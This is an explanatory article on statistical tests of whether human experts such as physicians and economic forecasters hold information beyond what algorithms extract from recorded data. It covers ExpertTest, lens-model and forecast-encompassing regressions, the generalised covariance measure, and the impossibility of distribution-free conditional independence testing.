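# Formal tests of whether human experts add information beyond an algorithm

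## The question, and why comparing accuracy does not answer it

A statistical test for human expertise assesses whether an expert's predictions hold information about an outcome that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. In the standard example, an emergency physician has to decide whether to admit a patient who is bleeding from the gut. She examines him, talks to him, and notices things that nobody records. A risk score adds up points for a few entries in his health record. The score may well be more accurate on average, but the physician may still know something about this patient that it leaves out. A hospital needs to find out whether she does in order to decide how far to rely on the score.

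In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues at MIT and the Yale School of Medicine turned this into a hypothesis test that a hospital can run on past cases. The test checks whether, among patients with similar records, physicians' decisions are still associated with the patients' later outcomes. If they are, the hospital has a reason to combine physician and score. If not, it might consider automating the decision, or at least limiting how often a physician may override the score. Alur and colleagues caution that there are often other reasons to prefer a human decision maker, and that nobody should read a result of their test as a recommendation to automate.

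### What a contest of accuracy leaves open

Experts have rarely predicted more accurately than formulas. By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published his review, about 20 studies had compared clinicians with a formula, and the formula did at least as well in all of them, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). In the 136 studies that Grove later collected, the formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians were better in 8. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the formula's average advantage at about 10%. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies of criminal offending, with 45,673 risk judgments,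 and again found that the tools were more accurate.

In most of those 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had, and more. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study in which Sarbin asked college counselors to predict freshmen's grades. The counselors read test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about each student's life, and then held an interview. An equation that used only the high school record and an aptitude score was as accurate as the counselors for women and more accurate for men. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians fared relatively worse when interview data were among the inputs. But total accuracy depends on both what experts know and how well they use it, so these results don't show that the interviews were useless. Sarbin's figures would look much the same if the counselors had learned something real in the interviews but lost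 the advantage by weighing the grades and test scores badly.

Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction. An expert may beat a particular algorithm only because the algorithm is poor, and may have done no more than read the same record more carefully.

Accuracy also depends on which errors the expert is trying to avoid. A physician who is most worried about sending home a patient who will bleed to death admits many people who turn out to be fine, and a plain count of errors includes each of those admissions. She may still be good at distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones and have deliberately set a low threshold for admission.

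### The set-up and the null hypothesis

The tests involve four quantities. The *features*, X, are the recorded inputs that an algorithm may use. The *outcome*, Y, is what the expert and the algorithm both predict, as recorded in the data. The *expert prediction*, Ŷ, is the expert's forecast, or a decision that researchers interpret as a forecast. For example, admitting a patient counts as predicting that something will go wrong. *Private information*, U, is anything the expert perceives that is relevant to the outcome but not included in the features. Testing for U is difficult because it is not recorded in the data.

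In the model of Alur and colleagues, outcome and prediction each depend on X and U in some unknown way, with random noise on top:

Y = f(X, U) + ε₁

Ŷ = g(X, U) + ε₂

The noise ε₁ is the part of the outcome that neither X nor U explains, and ε₂ is arbitrary variation in the expert's judgment. As an example of the latter, Alur and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Eren and Mocan, which found that judges gave longer juvenile sentences after the Louisiana State University football team unexpectedly lost.

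The claim under test is *conditional independence*: once the features are known, the expert's prediction says nothing more about the outcome. In symbols,

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

This can hold in two ways. U may have no effect on the outcome, as when a patient's good cheer impresses the physician but is unrelated to his bleeding. Or U may have no effect on the prediction, as when the patient's pallor is a real warning sign and the physician misses it. The prediction contains information beyond the record only if U affects both Y and Ŷ. The expert need not be able to say what that information is, or even know that she is using it.

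Independence also fails if the expert is reliably wrong. Suppose that, among patients with the same record, those she sends home do worse than those she admits. Her decisions then carry information, which a hospital could in principle use by reversing them. Rejecting H₀ therefore does not by itself show that the expert's judgment is good, because the direction of the relationship matters. The set-up also assumes that every outcome is recorded and that the prediction does not change the outcome, and neither assumption is safe in medicine.

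### The statistical terms, on a hundred patients

Suppose 100 patients have identical records. The physicians admit 50 of them and send 50 home. Later, 30 of those admitted and 10 of those sent home suffer a bad outcome. Any algorithm that uses only these records must treat all 100 patients alike.

*Covariance* measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. To calculate it, we subtract each quantity's average from its value in each case, multiply the two differences, and average the products across all cases. For two yes-or-no quantities, this equals the share of cases where both are "yes" minus the share we would expect if the two were unrelated. The share of patients who were both admitted and had a bad outcome is 0.30. If admission and outcome were unrelated, it would be 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, so the covariance is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10.

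A covariance is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the units and on how much each quantity varies. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. For two yes-or-no quantities, statisticians call this correlation the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, and in the example it is about 0.41. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) use it in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* to show how closely physicians' decisions track outcomes within groups of patients with the same record.

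Covariance measures only linear relationships. If outcomes are bad when a forecast is very high or very low, and good in between, the covariance can be zero even though the forecast is highly informative. When both quantities are yes-or-no, the relationship cannot curve in this way, so zero covariance means they are independent.

The *null hypothesis* is the default claim that a researcher tries to refute, here H₀. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting data at least as extreme as those observed. Imagine dealing the 50 admissions out at random among the 100 patients. A split of 30 to 10, or one still more lopsided in that direction, would come up less than once in a thousand deals. Chance is a poor explanation. (The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.)

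The *false-positive rate* is how often a test rejects a null hypothesis that is true. A researcher who rejects whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less accepts a false-positive rate of about 5%, provided the test is valid. *Power* is how often a test rejects a null hypothesis that is false, and it depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose the same proportions came from only 10 patients, with 5 admitted, of whom 3 do badly, and 5 sent home, of whom 1 does badly. Random dealing gives a split at least that lopsided about one time in four. The physicians may be as perceptive as before, but 10 patients are too few to show it. Failing to reject H₀ is therefore weak evidence that the experts add nothing, unless there is reason to think the test had enough power to detect a contribution.

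### Two experts who both lose to the algorithm

Alur and colleagues make the case against comparing accuracy with a small artificial example. The outcome is the sum of a recorded feature, an unrecorded one and some noise:

Y = X + U + ε₁

The algorithm has X and nothing else. Its best prediction, if it minimizes squared error, is X itself. The informed expert perceives both X and U but uses them crudely, noting only whether each is positive or negative:

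Ŷ = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

Here sign(X) is +1 when X is above zero and −1 when it is below. The uninformed expert perceives only X:

Ŷ = sign(X) + ε₂

Suppose X, U and both noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) is then 2.00 for the algorithm, about 2.81 for the informed expert and about 3.40 for the uninformed expert. Always predicting zero would give an error of 3.00.

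The algorithm's error of 2.00 consists of 1 from U, which it cannot access, and 1 from noise in the outcome. No algorithm restricted to X can do better. The informed expert's error of 2.81 includes the same outcome noise, but she cuts the error due to U from 1 to about 0.40. She then adds about 0.40 by reducing X to its sign, an error the algorithm avoids, and another 1 through her own noise. These additions are larger than her gain from U. Even if a statistician rescales her predictions in the best possible linear way, her error is about 2.15, still worse than the algorithm's.

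Both experts look dispensable when ranked by accuracy. But among cases with the same X, the covariance between the informed expert's predictions and the outcomes is about 0.80, a correlation of 0.40, while for the uninformed expert both are exactly zero. The informed expert also has the better accuracy score, but that score is not a reliable way to identify her. If the variance of her noise doubled, her error would rise to 3.81, above that of the uninformed expert, who perceives nothing beyond the record, yet she would still be the only one of the two with information to add.

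The published simulation uses a slightly different version, with X spread evenly between −2 and 2 and U between −1 and 1. The errors are 1.33 for the algorithm and 2.67 for the informed expert, or 1.92 after rescaling. Alur and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 cases each and ran their procedure, ExpertTest, which swaps predictions between closely matched cases and checks whether accuracy falls. With a threshold of 0.05, it detected the informed expert in 94% of the datasets. When they matched cases on U as well as X, so that the expert had no private information left, it raised a false alarm in 3%. The example suits the method because it has a single feature and plenty of cases, so the 94% can't be used to judge the test's power on hospital data.

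### All the features, or one score

The meaning of a rejection depends on what the researcher uses as X. If X is the full set of recorded features, two patients with the same features get the same output from every algorithm that uses only those features, whether a points table or a large neural network. If physicians can tell such patients apart, they are using information that no such algorithm could supply, including algorithms not yet built. The researcher therefore does not need an algorithm for comparison. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) relies on this when it applies the same null hypothesis to college advisors and their students. The advising data contain no recorded risk scores, but the test still covers any algorithm that uses only the administrative records.

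Suppose instead that X is a single score. The researcher now compares patients with equal scores, and a rejection shows that physicians add information to the score, but not necessarily to the full health record. For example, the Glasgow-Blatchford score grades the risk from bleeding in the gut from 0 to 23 but ignores blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A physician who asks about blood thinners can therefore distinguish patients with equal scores. If the health record lists the patient's medicines, a better algorithm could distinguish them too, and the test has found only a flaw in the score. If the record doesn't list them, which Alur and colleagues think is likely for people who have had little contact with the health system, the physician has private information.

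The same problem can arise from how the features are coded. The Glasgow-Blatchford score sorts hemoglobin into a few bands. If X contains only the band and the physician has read the exact number on the laboratory report, she may be able to tell apart two patients who are identical on X, using only information that is already in the computer. "Any algorithm" means any algorithm restricted to X as the researcher has defined it, and a coarse X makes experts look better.

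Testing against all the features gives a stronger conclusion than testing against a single score, but it has less statistical power. Even with nine features, each taking only a few values, most patients are close to unique, so a test that compares similar patients has few comparisons to make. Patients with equal scores are easy to find. In the 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues describe the two choices as the extremes of a spectrum. Testing against all the features makes a strong claim that the data can barely support, while testing against one score makes a well-supported claim that applies only to that score. They look for a position in between, which keeps X rich but compares only against a limited class of models that an organization could feasibly use.

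### When the algorithm gets new inputs

Both kinds of result stop applying when the algorithm's inputs change. This is obvious for a single score, since a new score is a new X. It is easier to forget for a test against all the features, because "no algorithm" sounds permanent. If a hospital adds the triage nurse's written notes, or an image, to the inputs, part of what used to be U is now in X. If the notes mention the blood thinners, the physician no longer has an advantage on that point, and only a new test on the enlarged record can show whether any other advantage is left.

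A negative result may also stop holding when new features are added, because they can make an expert's observations informative. Suppose a sign points to danger in patients with one condition and to safety in patients with another. If the record does not show which condition a patient has, the two effects can cancel out, and a physician who reports the sign accurately appears to add nothing. Once the record includes the condition, her observation becomes informative.

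Algorithms can now use written notes. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers gave the emergency records of 76 Boston patients to two physicians and to a preview version of o1, a 2024 language model from OpenAI. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study* reports that the model's diagnosis was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, and the physicians' in 50% and 55%. The records included brief descriptions written by staff, which a points-based score ignores. We can infer little from a test in which physicians added information to such a score about whether they would add any to a model that reads the notes.

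The study does not settle that question either, because its physicians also worked from the record alone and never met the patients. By design they had no U, except perhaps their training, so the result concerns how well each side reads text. Epocrates, a medical reference service, notes that the gap was widest at initial triage, when the record contains the least information. A physician at the bedside would also have the most to go on besides the record at that point. Measuring what physicians learn at the bedside would require decisions by physicians who had seen their patients, and a comparison among patients whose complete records, including notes, a model cannot distinguish.

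### Why added information is necessary for complementarity, and not enough

*Complementarity* means that a human and an algorithm together perform better than either alone. Alur and colleagues describe their test as checking a necessary condition for it. If Y and Ŷ are independent given X, then Ŷ adds no information about Y once X is known. No weighting, committee or override rule that combines X and Ŷ can then predict Y better than the best prediction from X alone.

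This argument concerns only the best algorithm that can be built from X. If the algorithm is badly built, an expert with no private information may still help a good deal by using the features better. A hospital with such an algorithm could get the same benefit from a better one.

That the condition is not sufficient is easy to see from the artificial example. The errors below are for the standard normal version.

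| Method of prediction | With the informed expert | With the uninformed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 2.81 | 3.40 |
| Algorithm alone | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Plain average of expert and algorithm | 1.80 | 2.35 |
| Algorithm plus the best linear correction from the expert | 1.68 | 2.00 |

With the informed expert, a plain average of the two predictions beats the algorithm alone, and a well-chosen correction does better still. The correction takes the part of her prediction that X does not explain, Ŷ − sign(X), and adds about 0.4 times that to the algorithm's prediction, X. But if the organization lets her overrule the algorithm whenever she disagrees, the error goes back up to 2.81, which is worse than using the algorithm alone. With the uninformed expert, the best correction is zero, and averaging increases the error.

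Whether private information leads to better predictions depends on the rule for combining the expert's judgment with the algorithm's, which has to be estimated from data. The gain may also be too small to justify paying for the expert's time. Moreover, the test uses predictions made under past conditions, and people respond to algorithms in ways that are hard to foresee. A physician who sees the algorithm's score may defer to it in the cases where her own impression was most valuable, or stop asking the questions that gave her an advantage.

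## Regression tests, and a limit on every test

Researchers used ordinary regression to test for expert knowledge decades before Alur and colleagues proposed their test. They predict the outcome from both the model's forecast and the expert's judgment, then check whether the expert's coefficient differs from zero. If it does, her judgment adds information beyond the model's forecast. Psychologists and economists each have a version of this check. Both can mislead if the regression gets the shape of a relationship wrong, because the expert's judgment may then explain some of the resulting error.

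### The lens model equation

Psychologists who study judgment call the recorded inputs *cues*. In Egon Brunswik's *lens model*, a researcher fits two linear regressions on the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judgment. The Brunswik Society (2025) describes an early application by Hammond, from 1955, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

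The *lens model equation* divides such a correlation into a part that runs through the cues and a part that does not. Tucker published it in 1964, after the editor of *Psychological Review* had sent him another team's manuscript to review, as the Brunswik Society (2022) recounts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write it in this form:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²))

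Here rₐ is the correlation between judgment and outcome. Rₑ measures how well a linear model of the cues predicts the outcome, Rₛ measures how well a second linear model of the cues predicts the judgment, and G measures how closely the two models' predictions agree. C is the correlation between the two models' residuals, the parts of the outcome and the judgment that they leave unexplained. A judge with useful private information should have a positive C, because her judgments tend to differ from their model's predictions in the same direction as the outcomes differ from theirs.

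In the artificial example with two experts, the outcome is X + U plus noise. The informed expert's predictions have a correlation of 0.53 with the outcome. The equation splits this into about 0.27 through X and 0.27 through C, which is 0.37. The uninformed expert's predictions have a correlation of 0.33 with the outcome, and their C is zero.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected these statistics from 78 papers, covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The average rₐ was 0.55. The average C was only 0.05, which adds about 0.02 to rₐ when the other terms are at their averages. But many experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them, which they thought reasonable given how experimenters generate their data. The average is therefore weak evidence about experts at work. C averaged 0.03 in tasks where the researcher gave the judges the cues, and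 0.13 where the judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take the difference as a sign that judges were using information missing from the researchers' models.

The judges usually lost more through inconsistency than they gained in this way. A linear model of a judge keeps her average weighting of the cues and discards everything else, including any private information. Such models had an average correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.55 for the judges.

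### Forecast encompassing

Economists have long had rival forecasts of the same quantity to compare. One forecast *encompasses* another if the other has nothing to add to it. Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, proposed a test of this that needs no data from a model's owners except their forecasts. As The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* sets it out, the analyst regresses the errors of one forecast on the other forecast. If M is the model's forecast and Ŷ the expert's, the regression is

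Y − M = λŶ + error

and a λ different from zero means that the expert's forecast helps to predict the model's mistakes.

Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, regressed the outcome on both forecasts at once:

Y = α + βM + γŶ + error

If γ is zero, the expert's forecast adds nothing to the model's, and if β is zero, the model's forecast adds nothing to hers. If neither is zero, each contains information that the other lacks. Some economists forced β and γ to sum to one. An earlier paper, *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts* (Fair and Shiller, 1988), does not, because two worthless forecasts should both get a coefficient of zero. It also requires that no forecast use data from the period it predicts, because a model with enough parameters can fit its own data perfectly and would then get a coefficient of one whether or not it was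 any good.

In their 1988 paper, Fair and Shiller examined forecasts of US output between 1976 and 1986, including those of two commercial firms, DRI and WEFA. Both firms used judgment to adjust their models' forecasts, so the published forecasts were partly the work of experts. They compared these with unadjusted forecasts from Fair's own model. One quarter ahead, the firms' forecasts and the model's each contained information that the other lacked. Four quarters ahead, the model still added information to the firms' forecasts, while the firms' forecasts got weights of about a third, with t-statistics of 1.64 and 1.75, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. With only 37 overlapping forecasts, these results are weak evidence that the firms had nothing to add.

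Fair and Shiller also found that either firm's one-quarter forecast got a negative coefficient when they paired it with the average from a survey of forecasters, who had answered later in the quarter. To explain this, they suppose that A is the best forecast from early information, B is the correction that later news calls for, and only a third of the survey's respondents use the news. The survey average is then A + B/3 and the firm's forecast is A. The best forecast, A + B, equals three times the survey's minus twice the firm's. The firm gets a coefficient of −2 even though it made the best possible use of what it knew and knew nothing that the respondents did not. A non-zero coefficient on the expert may therefore only mean that her forecast helps to correct a competitor that uses its own information badly.

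Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, applied the same reasoning to managers and statistical models. They studied five business forecasting situations, each with managers' forecasts and a simple model built from a database, and devised a method for isolating the managers' intuition. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, reports that models and managers were about equally accurate. A combination of the two did better than either in all five situations. On average it raised R², the share of variance explained, by 0.09 over the better of the two, a gain of 16%, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a simple rule that weights the model and the manager equally, so no weights have to be estimated.

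According to Feddersen, the managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variance that the models left unexplained. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, far above the typical C in the lens model studies. Some of that 25% may reflect private information that was not in the database, such as a supply shortage or a planned promotion. But the models were simple, and the managers may also have made better use of the variables that were in the database.

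### When the regression has the wrong shape

Suppose the outcome depends on the square of a recorded feature, and the expert knows this:

Y = X² + ε₁

Ŷ = X² + ε₂

As before, X and the two noise terms are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The expert has no private information. Once X is known, the outcome varies only with ε₁ and her prediction only with ε₂. Since ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, the null hypothesis of conditional independence is true.

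If the analyst controls for X with a straight line, the best line is flat and X appears useless, because high and low values of X both go with high outcomes. All of X² stays in both sets of residuals, which have a covariance of 2 and a variance of 3 each, so their correlation is 0.67. In the regression of Y on X and Ŷ, the expert's coefficient is 0.67 and R² rises from zero to 0.44. With only 100 cases, the t-statistic would be around 9, and more cases would make the result look even more certain. The analyst would conclude that the expert knows something no algorithm could find in the data, even though adding X² as a control would reduce the expert's coefficient to zero.

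The lens model's C has the same ambiguity. Karelaia and Hogarth note that it can differ from zero because the researcher omitted a variable, because judges used the cues nonlinearly, or both. The difference between 0.13 and 0.03 suggests omitted variables, but does not rule out nonlinear use of the cues.

A regression test can mislead even when it uses a single risk score. If the danger to patients rises steeply near the top of the scale and the analyst fits a straight line, physicians who simply admit everyone with a high score may appear to have information beyond the score.

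One remedy is to control for X with something more flexible than a line, such as a smooth curve or a collection of decision trees. The analyst would then want a guarantee that the test won't give false positives, whatever the true shape is.

### Why no test can be valid for every distribution

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that a test with such a guarantee has no power against any alternative when the features are continuous. If the test rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which Y and Ŷ are independent given X, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which they are dependent given X. It therefore does no better than a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time. The result holds for any sample size and any permitted false-positive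 rate.

The proof works by hiding the expert's prediction inside the features. For example, physicians at a hospital might notice pallor and admit patients accordingly, so that their decisions carry private information. We could then change the ninth decimal place of each patient's hemoglobin reading to 1 if the patient was admitted and 0 if the patient was sent home. Anyone who reads the altered hemoglobin values to nine decimals already knows the decision, so the decision adds nothing to X and the null hypothesis is exactly true. But because the readings have barely changed, a test that usually rejects the null on the original data will usually reject it on the altered data too, where rejecting is an error. If the test is sensitive to the ninth decimal, the same method works with the twentieth. Shah and Peters do this with binary digits, and add a little noise so that the altered distribution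 is still continuous.

The theorem holds even though some dependent distributions are far from every independent one. Shah and Peters show that the difference can be at least 1/24 in *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Testing is still difficult because the test has to guard against all the independent distributions at once, and mixtures of them can come arbitrarily close to any dependent one.

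The theorem also covers yes-or-no outcomes and predictions, so recording only "admitted" or "sent home" does not avoid the problem. The problem arises because X is continuous. If X takes only a few values, the analyst can run an ordinary test of independence within each value, as with the hundred patients who had identical records. Shuffling the predictions among such patients controls the false-positive rate without any further assumption. Hospital records are too detailed for many patients to match exactly, even though they are technically discrete because measurements such as hemoglobin are rounded.

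An analyst with rich features therefore has to assume something about how those features relate to the decisions and the outcomes. Analysts usually assume some form of smoothness, meaning that patients with nearly the same records have nearly the same chances of being admitted and of having a bad outcome. This rules out the hospital with decisions hidden in its decimals, but it also rules out more realistic cases, such as a protocol that sends patients to different wards on either side of a sharp cutoff. Matching similar cases, the other main approach, relies on the same kind of assumption.

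More data does not remove the need for this assumption, since the theorem holds at every sample size. Shah and Peters note one alternative, which is to know the distribution of one variable given the features. For physicians' admission decisions, that would mean knowing how likely they are to admit a patient with any given record, which a hospital can only estimate. So when a test rejects, either the experts have information beyond the features, or the features relate to decisions and outcomes more irregularly than the analyst allowed for.

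### The generalised covariance measure

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Shah and Peters argue that analysts should use tests whose assumptions they can judge. Their test, the *generalised covariance measure*, turns the problem into one of prediction, which statisticians have more experience with. In the notation used here, the steps are as follows.

1. Regress the outcome Y on the features X with any flexible method, and subtract the fitted value from each outcome.
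2. Regress the expert prediction Ŷ on X in the same way, and subtract again.
3. For each case i, multiply the two residuals to get Rᵢ. The product is positive if the expert's prediction and the outcome both came out higher than the features suggested, or both lower.
4. Average the products, divide by their standard deviation, and multiply by the square root of the number of cases:

T = √n × mean(Rᵢ) / sd(Rᵢ)

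If the null hypothesis is true and the regressions are good enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A negative T means that the expert's departures from the record tend to be in the wrong direction.

The correlations given earlier for the two artificial experts, 0.40 and zero, are correlations between these residuals. Subtracting the best predictions based on X leaves U + ε₁ in the outcome and sign(U) + ε₂ in the informed expert's prediction. The average product of these residuals is the average size of U, or √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and each has a variance of 2, so their correlation is 0.80/2 = 0.40. The uninformed expert's residual is just ε₂, so its correlation with the outcome's residual is zero. With 100 cases and perfectly estimated regressions, T would average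 a little over 4 for the informed expert and zero for the uninformed one.

The correlation also determines how much the informed expert could help. At best, a linear prediction of one residual from another removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation, which is 0.16 here. The best linear correction therefore cuts the algorithm's error from 2.00 to about 1.68. A Fair–Shiller regression on X and Ŷ would cut it only to 1.73, because a straight line in X can't fully remove the sign(X) term from her prediction.

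The main condition on the two regressions is that the product of their mean squared errors, each measured against the true average relationship, shrinks faster than 1/n. It is enough for each error to shrink faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 cases, both errors should therefore be well below 0.01 (on a scale where the noise has a variance of about 1), a much looser standard than 1/n, or 0.0001. This looser standard is enough because the bias in T comes from multiplying the error of one regression by the error of the other. In the X² example, the average product is zero as long as either of the two curves is exactly right. The remaining conditions are milder. Each regression's error must still shrink to zero when weighted by the variance of the other residual, and the products Rᵢ must have a finite, nonzero variance.

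Even this loose standard is hard to meet with many features. If the relationships have no special structure, Shah and Peters's condition requires at least one of them to have smoothness of at least half the number of features. For nine features, that is roughly four and a half derivatives, which nobody can check in hospital data. The condition is easier to satisfy if only a few features matter and their effects are linear.

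Shah and Peters simulated what happens otherwise. They made Y and Ŷ the same wavy function of X, plus separate noise, so that the null hypothesis was true, and used boosted decision trees for the regressions. With 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cases, they could find a function wavy enough to make the test reject the null hypothesis more than 5% of the time. The trees failed to fit the waves, which left the same pattern in both sets of residuals, as with the straight line and X².

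### What the measure misses

The generalised covariance measure detects dependence only if the covariance between Y and Ŷ, given the features, is non-zero on average over all cases. It can miss curved relationships, and it will also miss effects that cancel out. Suppose physicians read some sign correctly in the older half of patients and backwards in the younger half, so that the covariance is 0.10 in the first group and −0.10 in the second. T will then be centred on zero however many patients there are, although the decisions are informative in both groups. Effects can cancel out in this way even with yes-or-no data.

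Testing for any dependence between the two residuals, rather than just covariance, can produce false rejections, as Shah and Peters show. Suppose the outcome and the expert's prediction are both harder to predict from the record in the same patients, but are otherwise unrelated. Large residuals will then tend to occur together, with random signs. The residuals are therefore dependent even though the expert knows nothing beyond X, and a test for any dependence would falsely reject the null hypothesis. The generalised covariance measure avoids this error because the products of the residuals still average zero.

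Shah and Peters suggest widening the search more safely by transforming the prediction or the outcome before running the test, using functions that may also involve the features. In the age example, the analyst could reverse the sign of the prediction for younger patients, so that the two effects add up instead of canceling. She could try many such transformations and take the largest absolute value of T, with a higher threshold to account for the number of attempts. But she has to choose them without looking at the data she is testing, so she needs some idea beforehand of which patients the physicians might read differently.

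## Swapping predictions between matched cases

ExpertTest does not use regressions. Alur and colleagues pair patients with the same or nearly the same record, swap the physicians' decisions within some pairs, and check whether the decisions then fit the outcomes less well. If physicians know nothing beyond the record, the swaps should not matter.

### The procedure

The researcher starts with n past cases, each with features X, an outcome Y and an expert prediction Ŷ. She chooses the number of pairs L, a measure of the distance between two sets of features, the number of repetitions K, and a loss function that scores predictions against outcomes, such as mean squared error or the number of mistakes. The test in Alur and colleagues then follows these steps.

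1. Find the two cases with the closest features and set them aside as a pair. Repeat with the remaining cases until there are L pairs. No case belongs to two pairs.
2. Calculate the expert's loss on the paired cases.
3. Toss a fair coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two expert predictions, and on tails, leave them alone. Features and outcomes stay where they are.
4. Calculate the loss on the altered dataset.
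5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are K altered datasets.
6. Calculate τ, the share of altered datasets with a lower loss than the original. Where the losses are equal, toss a coin to decide whether the altered dataset counts as lower.

A small τ means that the expert's actual predictions fit the outcomes better than nearly all the swapped versions. If only 8 of 1,000 altered datasets do better, τ is 0.008. The researcher rejects conditional independence when τ is at or below her threshold, α. (*Discretion in the Loop* adapts the procedure, under the name ExpertTest\*, to actions that are meant to change the outcome.)

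### Why the swaps make a fair comparison

The test relies on *exchangeability*. Random quantities are exchangeable if putting them in a different order leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

Suppose two patients have identical records, and physicians admit 70% of patients with that record. They admitted one of the two and sent the other home. Under the null hypothesis, the decisions are unrelated to the outcomes once we know the record. The probability that physicians admit the first patient and send the second home is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the reverse is equally probable. Given that they admitted exactly one of the two, each patient had a one-half probability of being the one admitted, whichever patient later did badly. We can therefore simulate the physicians' decisions under the null hypothesis by flipping a fair coin to choose which patient is admitted.

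The original dataset is then one of K + 1 datasets that all come from the same process. Its loss is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 losses, so it will be in the lowest 5% about 5% of the time.

The 70% canceled out of this calculation, as 20% or 95% would have, so the researcher doesn't need a model of the expert. ExpertTest only swaps decisions that the physicians actually made. Two of the methods that inspired it, model-X knockoffs and the conditional permutation test, require the distribution of the expert's predictions given the features, which a hospital can only estimate.

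### Yes-or-no decisions and the sign test

When decisions and outcomes are both yes-or-no, most swaps don't change the number of mistakes. If physicians admitted both patients in a pair, swapping the decisions has no effect. If the decisions differ but both patients did badly, swapping only moves a mistake from one patient to the other. Only pairs that differ in both decision and outcome are informative.

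Take the hundred patients with identical records, of whom 30 of the 50 admitted and 10 of the 50 sent home did badly. Pairing them at random would give roughly these numbers:

| Type of pair | Pairs out of 50 | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| The admitted patient did badly, the one sent home did not | 12 | Adds two mistakes |
| The patient sent home did badly, the admitted one did not | 2 | Removes two mistakes |
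| Same decision or same outcome for both | 36 | None |

ExpertTest is essentially a *sign test*. We count the informative pairs and how many the expert ordered correctly, then calculate how often a fair coin would do at least as well. Here the physicians ordered 12 of 14 correctly, which a coin would match or beat about 0.6% of the time.

As Alur and colleagues point out, the result does not depend on how a hospital weighs false alarms against missed cases. Any swap that changes the number of errors either adds one of each or removes one of each. The test therefore does not penalize a physician who admits too many patients because she fears missing a bleed, whereas a count of errors would. But her caution does reduce the number of informative pairs, because she sends so few patients home.

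When informative pairs are few, the published procedure rejects slightly too often because the coin tosses in step 6 give ties half weight. With 15 correct out of 20, τ is around 0.013 rather than 0.021. With 14 correct, τ is typically about 0.039, although random guessing would do at least that well 5.8% of the time. A researcher can avoid this problem by counting every tie against the expert.

Second, the test is one-sided. An expert who orders only 5 of 20 pairs correctly is probably using real information backwards, but her τ would be about 0.99. Detecting this would require a second test for unusually high losses.

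### What imperfect matches do to the false-positive rate

If the two patients in a pair have different records, a fair coin is no longer quite right. Physicians may have been more likely to admit one of them because of the record itself. Theorem 1 in Alur and colleagues limits the damage. If the null hypothesis is true, then

P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ε)^L + 1/(K + 1)

The first term, α, is the false-positive rate the researcher intended. The last term comes from using a finite number of altered datasets, K. It is 0.001 when K = 1,000, and a larger K makes it smaller but takes more computing time.

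The middle part, 1 − (1 − ε)^L, accounts for imperfect matches. Each pair has some true probability, given the features, that its two predictions would have been swapped. This probability is exactly one half when the features are identical. ε is the largest gap between this probability and one half in any of the L pairs. To prove the bound, Alur and colleagues compare L fair coins with L coins that have the true probabilities. If the same random numbers generate both sets of flips, the two coins for a given pair disagree with probability at most ε. All L pairs agree with probability at least (1 − ε)^L, so imperfect matches can make the test go wrong with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^L.

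With exact matches, ε is zero and the middle part disappears. With ε = 0.001 and L = 100, it is about 0.095, so a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% might have a real rate of nearly 15%. An ε of 0.001 is a very close match. For patients whom physicians admit about half the time, the admission rates for the two records differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. If physicians instead admit 80% of patients with one record and 78% with the other, ε is about 0.03. With 100 such pairs, the middle part is 0.95, which makes the guarantee worthless.

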